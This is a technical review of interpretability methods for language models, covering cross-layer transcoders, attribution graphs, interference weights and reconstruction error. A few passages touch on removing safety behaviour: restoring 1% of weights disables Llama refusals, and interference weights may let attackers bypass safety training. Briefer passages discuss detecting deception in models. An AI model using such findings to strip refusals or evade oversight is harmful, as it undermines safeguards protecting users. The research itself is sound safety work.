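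Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, changed how a CLT distributes its active features among layers. For each token, their method ranks the features of all layers together and keeps a fixed number with the highest scores, where

score = activation · length of the feature's joined decoder vector

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on Qwen3-8B-Base shared a budget of 360 active features per token across the model's 36 layers, an average of ten per layer. A second CLT kept exactly ten in every layer. The shared budget gave a slightly better reconstruction, leaving 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained instead of 27.64%. It improved reconstruction in the first 27 layers but worsened it in the last nine.

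Most layers from 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 active features, and the last layer received 0.9. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of active features correlated at 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The first layers were an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was among the easiest to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with Lange and colleagues' argument that early features can write to later layers with little extra overhead. They also found that earlier features partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers, which is why those layers need so few features of their own.

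The ranking rule may add to the imbalance. If a first-layer feature writes a vector of length r to each of the 36 layers, the concatenated vector has length 6r. A last-layer feature writes one vector of length r, so at equal activation the early feature scores six times as high.

The attribution graphs also improved. The share of influence that ran from the prompt to the output entirely through features, rather than reconstruction errors, rose from 0.577 to 0.617. But this measure can't detect skipped steps. The CLT in the toy model of Lange and colleagues makes no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect score while leaving out half the mechanism. To find a skipped step, researchers have to intervene in the original model, for instance by blocking what one layer passes to the next, and check whether the CLT predicts the result.

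## From an explanation of one prompt to weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt by showing how the active features influenced one another. A global account needs connections between features that hold on every prompt, and these are much harder to interpret. Because features overlap, two features can have a strong connection that serves no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, says that Anthropic's researchers turned to single prompts mainly to avoid such connections.

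### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first run the model on the prompt and record its activations. They replace the MLP blocks with the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and add a fixed correction for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. They then freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

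With attention and normalisation frozen, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s. The weight w is the sum over all routes connecting the directions s writes with the direction t reads, either directly through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, s contributes 0.6 to the input of t. The contributions from all the edges into t add up to its total input, and t activates only if that total exceeds its threshold.

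Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. For each node, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute sizes of its incoming edges and rescale them to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct effects, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses 80% and 95%. Because the formula uses absolute sizes, a path that suppresses the chosen token counts as much as one that promotes it.

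The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

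These tests are weaker evidence for single edges than they appear, because the experimenters also hold attention patterns fixed during the intervention, which makes a direct effect in the graph almost certain to appear in the model. The tests are more informative about whether the later effects follow. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

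### What freezing attention hides

Freezing makes the graph exact and fast to compute, since one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a target. It also removes most of the interactions that keep separate effects from summing. In the local replacement model, only the features' own thresholds still cause interactions.

However, the graph treats each attention pattern as given. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out how features influence attention patterns. Freezing normalisation also prevents the self-repair that comes from rescaling. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the local replacement model often gets the size of a change wrong even when it gets the direction roughly right.

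For some prompts, the whole explanation lies in the attention computation that the graph leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

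Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of what was missing. Before a head turns its scores into an attention pattern, the score between two positions is a product of the residual streams at those positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) over features i at the query position and j at the key position, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors

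Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions and W combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, so the researchers list the largest. They also compute how much each head contributes to each edge to know which heads to examine.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched on two features, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the second feature from what these heads could match at the first "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead. To have this effect, the intervention had to cover 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the other heads' attention was frozen. Kamath and colleagues think other heads otherwise compensate, which is another case of self-repair.

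On the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the correct option. The researchers could not trace how the model computed that feature, because reconstruction errors hid its inputs.

Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted and another set did so if it didn't. The same heads distinguished a correct sum, 18+5=23, from an incorrect one. They also found which pairs of features drove the heads in each case, which is stronger evidence that the heads can be reused across prompts than similar attention patterns alone. They have not established what range of properties the heads can check.

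The repair has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But SAEs do not replace the MLP blocks as transcoders do, so effects through those blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The method also explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern, which depends on how the scores compare across positions. Raising every position's score by the same amount would leave the pattern unchanged. The data include the negative terms that keep a head from attending to other positions, but someone has to look for them by hand.

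Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to read. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that adds sparse attention features to the graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement models from the OpenMOSS group. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead reports training a model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attention-mediated effects in ten graphs then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. This approach explains the retrained model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

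### From edges to virtual weights

Features that matter on one prompt can be a poor guide to how a model does the same task on other prompts. The AI company Goodfire tested this on GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Its researchers chose features from the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined them on about 100 starting years. One feature contributed only when the starting year ended in 06 to 14. The most influential feature for the output "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Neither feature does the comparison for all years, and the researchers could not have learned this from the single graph.

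Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain the difficulty with a hypothetical case. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Their solution relies on a property of transcoders. When two features interact directly through the residual stream, the contribution of the earlier one splits into two factors:

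contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) · (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is the virtual weight, which can be computed once for the whole model. For a CLT, computing it starts with adding up the decoder vectors for every layer that writes to the stream before the target reads from it.

Virtual weights can reveal a feature's role without any example text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores went to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature represents Polish surnames. But virtual weights of this kind cover only direct effects at one token position. Any effect between positions passes through attention, whose strength changes with the prompt.

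### How overlap creates unneeded connections

To see why virtual weights can mislead, suppose a two-dimensional residual stream carries three features, for chess, French and legal text, which write along the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). For each one, a later feature reads along the same direction and should respond only to the same subject. The virtual weight is the dot product of the write and read directions, so the weight from chess to French is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

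| Writes | Read by later chess feature | Read by later French feature | Read by later legal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| French | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Legal | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1 |

The model needs only the three 1s. With three dimensions, the directions could be at right angles and every other weight would be 0. In two dimensions, some must overlap, which creates connections that have no purpose. These are the interference weights on Olah's 2024 list of hurdles. Olah and colleagues call the underlying effect weight superposition, because the connections between features have to share a small space just as the features do.

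A threshold can keep the interference from doing much harm. If the later French feature activates only when its input exceeds 0.7, a chess feature with an activation of 1 contributes 0.6 and does not trigger it, while an activation of 1.5 contributes 0.9 and triggers it. If such strong activations are rare, training does little to remove the connection, and someone reading the weights would find a strong link from chess to French.

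Size alone therefore can't identify the useful connections. If legal texts in the training data often contained French phrases, the weight of 0.28 from legal text to French might be useful, even though it is less than half the size of the useless weight from chess.

### Interference in toy models

To study interference where the right answer is known, Olah and colleagues trained a small network to copy its input through a narrow bottleneck:

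h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The input x has 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and h has 20 dimensions. The virtual weights from inputs to outputs are the entries of the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. Only the 100 diagonal entries, which connect each feature to its own copy in the output, serve the task. The other 9,900 are there because of the bottleneck.

The researchers trained a second network from a different random starting point and plotted each weight against its counterpart in the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because the same connections are useful for the task in both networks, but which features overlap depends on chance. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when it compared feature-to-output weights from two small language models.

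The toy networks matched language models best before training had finished. With further training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two networks, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree perfectly.

In this network, the real weights are easy to recognise. To make the problem harder, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated task:

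y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The matrix A specifies which inputs should affect which outputs. The experiment used 128 features in 16 dimensions and divided A into eight blocks, with no connections between blocks and about a tenth of the possible connections within each, which implies that only around 200 of the 16,384 possible weights are real. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off by size could separate them. The same overlap had appeared for a language-model feature that detects text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters.

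Olah and colleagues had trouble finding a set-up that behaved this way. In some set-ups, both networks arrived at the same arrangement of features, so comparing them would not have exposed the interference. They also could not find a set-up in which the overlap lasted until the end of training. The toy models therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how severe it is in a fully trained language model.

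Correlations between features can make large weights especially misleading. Another toy model had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them and included very large negative values. A large interference weight does no harm if its two features never occur on the same input.

### Two definitions and their cost

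One definition compares the network with an ideal one that has enough dimensions to keep its features apart. The interference is then the difference between the weight we observe and the ideal weight. The other definition looks at what each weight does:

ΔL = (loss with the weight set to zero) − (loss with the weight in place)

A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or makes no difference.

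The definitions can conflict. Suppose a useful connection should have a weight of 1 but has shrunk to 0.8 in the compressed network. On the first definition, the missing 0.2 is interference. On the second, the whole 0.8 is real, because removing it would do damage.

Each definition also has its own problems. Finding the ideal weights means training an enlarged model, which may use its extra capacity to learn connections the original model lacks. Measuring ΔL for one weight at a time misses interactions between weights.

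Olah and colleagues suggest that in practice one could learn a mask, a set of numbers that determines which virtual weights to keep. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) developed a mask-learning method that scores parts of a model jointly. At each training step, it picks at random how many parts to keep, suppresses the rest, and adjusts every part's score according to how well the output is preserved. They used a version of it on the ordinary weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that restoring 1% of them to their values before fine-tuning was enough to stop the model from refusing requests. Applying such a method to virtual weights would still require a score for every pair of features.

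The main obstacle to all of these approaches is the number of possible connections, which is n² for n features. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and therefore 900 trillion ordered pairs. Finding the ideal weights would mean storing a matrix on that scale and training it on a large amount of text. Measuring ΔL avoids storing the matrix but requires a separate test for each entry. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features, and a billion features would have 10¹⁸ pairs. They propose using the exact definitions only on small samples of weights, to check methods that need less computation.

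Another difficulty is that the ideal weights can't always be recovered the way a signal is recovered from a compressed recording. That method works only if the compressed weights are a sum of the ideal weights. Suppose two features share one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the two ideal weights would give 4.

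### Cheap ways to find the real weights

Olah and colleagues tested four measures that are easier to compute, and used ΔL itself as the ideal for comparison.

| Measure | What makes a connection rank highly |
|---|---|
| Original weight | The weight is large |
| Expected attribution | It has a large average effect on the target feature |
| Target-weighted attribution | It has a large effect when the target is strongly active |
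| Frequency | It often has some effect |

They counted a weight as real if its ΔL was above 0.0001. They plotted each measure's precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against its recall (the share of real weights that it selects). They concluded that recall was the wrong target, because missing one important weight is worse than missing many trivial ones. When they replaced recall with the total ΔL of the selected weights, the results looked "much more promising". But that total adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and doesn't measure the network's loss with all the rejected weights removed together.

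Ameisen and colleagues had already applied target-weighted attribution to a language model. For a source s and a target t with virtual weight V, it is

score = V · average(aₛ aₜ) / average(aₜ)

The averages cover a large sample of text. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated features. Ranking by this score removed most of these unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

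The score has two serious faults. It can rank a connection highly even when its virtual weight is almost zero, if the two features are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the score therefore depends on the choice of text and is no longer purely a property of the weights. The score also misses inhibition. If s suppresses t so effectively that the two are never active together, average(aₛ aₜ) is zero, and the account omits an important connection.

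Another option is to look at a narrower domain. Ameisen and colleagues took only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5. These connections apply to every such sum, not just to one prompt. But this method works by excluding most of the features that could interfere, and a global account has to include them.

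### Interference in a trained language model

Until recently, the evidence from real language models was indirect. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens of text. Even above the 99.9999th percentile, many positive weights linked features that were never active together in this sample. That suggests interference, although those features might be active together in other text.

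Anthropic's follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, gives a clearer case in a transformer with a single layer and no normalisation. After the token "IN", the largest virtual weight on the direct path to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

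The follow-up scores weights by effectiveness (how much they change the model's output probabilities) and helpfulness (ΔL). Ranking by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list, leaving plausible upper-case endings. It worked less well for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, where harmful weights remained mixed with helpful ones. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were also among the most helpful, so raw size is not always misleading.

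Examining one kind of weight at a time can cause a different error. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest direct inputs come from token positions. A second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, cancels nearly all the variation in the first, so their total is almost constant. Although both sets affect the feature, together they explain almost nothing about when it activates.

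The follow-up also measured how many virtual weights could be removed. Writing them all out turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit of prediction loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The remaining 15% still number about 50 million, 17 times the original parameter count. Filtering out interference therefore makes the account cleaner, but it remains large even for a one-layer model. The follow-up suggests that better features would help more than a better filter.

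### Whether interference can be ignored

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights when they study alignment, or whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Training reinforces weights that improve the model's predictions, and interference weights do not improve them. If a model has learned to deceive, for example, the mechanism probably consists of weights that training reinforced, not accidental overlaps. The pruning results partly fit this view, since the tiny model maintained its average performance after most of its virtual weights were removed.

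But the researchers are not fully convinced of the claim and say it needs serious scrutiny. They offer the weaker possibility that interference weights matter much less than real ones. They also suggest that whether a global analysis is possible may depend on which is true.

One reason for doubt is a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. In the chess example, an attacker could look for text that activates the chess feature at 1.5 and so wrongly triggers the French feature. An account without the weight from chess to French would predict that this can't happen. If the hypothesis is right, interference weights would matter for security even if we could learn nothing about the model's goals from them. Security and the model's goals are hard to separate when an attacker wants the model to ignore its safety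 training.

Unusual inputs pose a similar problem even without an attacker. Helpfulness is an average over the training data, so a weight that was useless there may still affect behaviour on new kinds of text. Averaging can also hide a weight that is useful only rarely. If a weight lowers the loss by 5 on one input in a million and does nothing otherwise, its ΔL is 0.000005. That is a twentieth of the cut-off in the toy experiment, so the filter would discard the weight as interference, even if that input were the one a safety researcher most needed to understand.

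## The part of the computation that the extracted features leave out

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) rebuild a model's activations only approximately. Interpretability researchers often call what these dictionaries miss "dark matter", but the term can mean either the features so rare that no dictionary has extracted them or the reconstruction error of an existing dictionary. These are different, because a dictionary can have a lot of one and little of the other.

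### Features too rare to extract

Olah described the first kind in the same 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* as his list of hurdles. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features on one of its Claude models. Some of these features represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, or more than a billion. Claude could also say who Olah was, although the SAE was a long way from having a feature for him. Features that store memorised passages of text might be rarer still.

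The estimate assumes one feature for each thing the model can recognise. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its neighbourhood and the type of business. It would then need far fewer features overall. Olah offered the figure as a rough argument and noted that rare features matter less because they seldom come up. He left open whether a much more efficient way of training dictionaries could find them. Without such a method, a global account would be incomplete for prompts that depend on rare knowledge.

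### The error of an existing dictionary

The second kind of dark matter is easier to measure. If x is an activation and SAE(x) is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, then

error(x) = x − SAE(x)

Researchers usually report the average size of this error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

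Rare features hardly affect this score. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, leaving it out adds error only on that token, so a dictionary with an FVU near zero could still lack most of the features in Olah's estimate. Shi and colleagues warn that papers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, whose values are not interchangeable.

Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the error may never reach zero. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant best described how the error falls as a dictionary grows. The constant is the error that would remain at any size. They speculated that it remains because activations contain something denser than features, such as random noise.

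Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix b on 150,000 activations to make b·x as close as possible to error(x), then tested it on 97,000 others. If an SAE fails to learn some directions in x, its error should contain the component of x along those directions, which a linear map can recover.

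The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A similar linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70–95%. SAEs of different sizes also reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this shrinkage alone doesn't explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was only about 0.5.

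Engels and colleagues used these predictions to divide the error into four parts.

| Part | Evidence for it | As the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Linearly predictable error that larger dictionaries remove | Shrinks |
| Remaining linear error | The fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear error | Expected to persist |
| Nonlinear error | The linear map can't predict it | Roughly constant in middle layers |
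| Encoder error | A better choice of active features removes it | Very small throughout |

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error (third row) stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active features per token was fixed. In some other layers it decreased a little. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. They suggest that it may contain nonlinear transformations of features, which an SAE could never learn as separate directions.

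The remaining linear error may arise because activations are a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that does not fit into a small number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that this is a proposed explanation. Nobody has isolated such a component in a trained model. The forecast that some linear error will always remain depends on extending two fitted curves beyond the largest dictionaries available.

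Further tests modestly supported the division into linear and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of one dictionary's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Those predictions got worse when the researchers replaced an activation with its reconstruction, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

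Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error had limited success. The researchers searched for a better combination of the dictionary's existing features for each activation, which reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Predicting the error from SAEs on earlier parts of the model did somewhat better, accounting for up to about 10% of the total error and 14% of the nonlinear error. Some of what looks like noise at one layer can therefore be traced to earlier features.

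### How a near-perfect score can hide a large error

Variance explained can also be badly misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the residual stream. PC1 dominates because early MLP blocks write enormous values into a few dimensions at a few token positions. These "massive activations" help create attention sinks and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

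Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The total score then splits into two parts:

FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

"Content" here means all the variance outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance (w = 0.999) and the dictionary misses a third of the content, the total FVU is only about 0.03%.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained, an error about 890 times larger than the reported one. Across the models they tested, the dictionaries missed 12–33% of the content variance.

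The factor of 890 is an extreme case. Delisle and Tan trained these dictionaries themselves, with only four times as many features as the activations have dimensions. In Gemma Scope 2, a published set of dictionaries, the content error was about 2.1 times the total error, and normalising the activations greatly reduced the gap in other published sets. Still, readers can't tell from a figure like 99.96% how much of the useful variation a dictionary has captured unless they know how dominant PC1 is in that model.

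PC1 also distorts judgements about which features matter. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0). A dictionary can rebuild it with one feature along (1, 0), or with two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), whose second coordinates cancel when the two are equally active. Ablating one of the two leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which adds a stray signal to the residual stream. The model's predictions get worse, so the ablated feature looks important, but the damage comes from how the dictionary happened to divide up PC1. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1 caused 88–100% as much damage as ablating the whole feature.

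How the dictionary divides up PC1 depends on its random starting point. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features in one dictionary had no match in another trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Researchers often use ablation to decide which features belong in a circuit, so two groups studying the same behaviour in the same model could find almost entirely different circuits because they trained separate dictionaries.

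To address this, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another dictionary from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the damage to the models' predictions from replacing the real activations with reconstructions, by up to 44%. But the content error fell by only 0.8–4.9% in most models. It fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which still leaves about 22% of the content variance unexplained. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features had a match. Most of the missing content is therefore a separate problem from PC1.

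### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows where some steps of a computation are missing, which a percentage of variance doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections for whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct, and these appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node influences later features but has no inputs of its own, so someone tracing a feature's causes backwards has to stop there and can't tell what the node represents.

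On average, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. Two further scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from these errors. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels all the way from the prompt without starting at an error node. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

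| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of dictionary explain nearly the same share of each node's inputs, but the CLT accounts for much more of the full route. A rough calculation suggests that this is because its paths are shorter. Keeping 80% of the influence at each step would leave about 60% after the CLT's average path of 2.3 steps, while keeping 78% would leave about 40% after the per-layer transcoders' average of 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the measured scores, so modest errors at each step can leave most of a long computation unexplained.

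Pruning a graph to make it readable removes more of the computation. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, counting the pruned nodes as errors. The default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. With 27 nodes, completeness fell to 0.58.

Errors are also larger on some prompts than on others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They don't find this surprising, because the CLT's training data contained little text of this kind. But a safety researcher would especially want to understand inputs like this one, and the error on them can be high even when the average error is low.

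The error nodes also limit what a graph can predict, because the local replacement model holds each error constant for a given prompt. In the real model, changing an early feature changes the later activations, and the CLT's error on them would usually change too. This is a practical concern because Engels and colleagues found that a good part of an SAE's error varies linearly with the activation. They didn't study CLTs, but a CLT's errors probably also depend on the activations it reads.

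Some omissions don't show up as error nodes. A graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on a feature staying inactive. For example, Haiku has features that make it decline to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph has to include the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". But there are tens of millions of inactive features, and there is no general way to know which ones to look for.

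The labels that people give to features can also leave out part of the computation. Even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check a feature on every possible input, they at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A graph with no error nodes could still contain mislabelled features like this, and no reconstruction score would detect them.

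### Running a model on its features alone

A stricter test is to drop the error corrections and replace every MLP block with the features. In this replacement model, the attention heads run as usual, but each layer's features read a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, so its inputs differ more from its training data with each layer.

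The largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, to exclude tokens that are too easy to predict. The match would presumably be better on ordinary text. The 50% figure also comes from a small research model, and CLTs for Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

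The 11.5% reconstruction error measures how well the CLT predicts each layer when it reads the original model's activations, while the 50% figure measures how well it does when its own predictions feed into later layers. This difference matters for a global account because a library of features can be fairly accurate at every layer and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour when nothing corrects its errors along the way.

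Larger dictionaries improve reconstruction, but that doesn't guarantee better predictions of an intervention's effects. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, larger CLTs matched the direction of the original model's changes slightly less well than smaller ones did, and after several layers they were also less accurate about the size of those changes.

### How often the graphs give an explanation

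In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so it isn't a success rate for text in general. It also reflects all the method's weaknesses, including the missing attention computation. Even in the successful cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

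When a graph lacks a mechanism, it is hard to know whether the model lacks it too. Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with that word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku might not have planned ahead, or the CLT might have had no feature for the word. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

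### Using neurons to avoid reconstruction error

One way to avoid reconstruction error is to build circuits from neurons instead of learned dictionary features, because an MLP block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write, plus any fixed bias. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because many respond to several unrelated things, and because they expected neuron circuits to be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the expectation about size came from an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the individual coordinates of an MLP block's output. Circuits built from the neurons themselves, meaning the values just after the nonlinear function and before the block combines them, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from those coordinates.

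They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Their score m was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For a circuit C, with M for the full model and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

To measure completeness, they replaced m(C) with the score of the model after ablating only the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that nothing outside it can do the task. (This differs from the completeness score for attribution graphs, where higher is better.)

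About 200 neurons, ranked with relevance patching (RelP), were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures across four types of sentence. SAE circuits needed a similar number of features. Unlike neuron circuits, which need no error term, the SAE circuits could also include the dictionary's error term as a unit if it scored highly enough. Some of their faithfulness could therefore come from a part that nobody can interpret.

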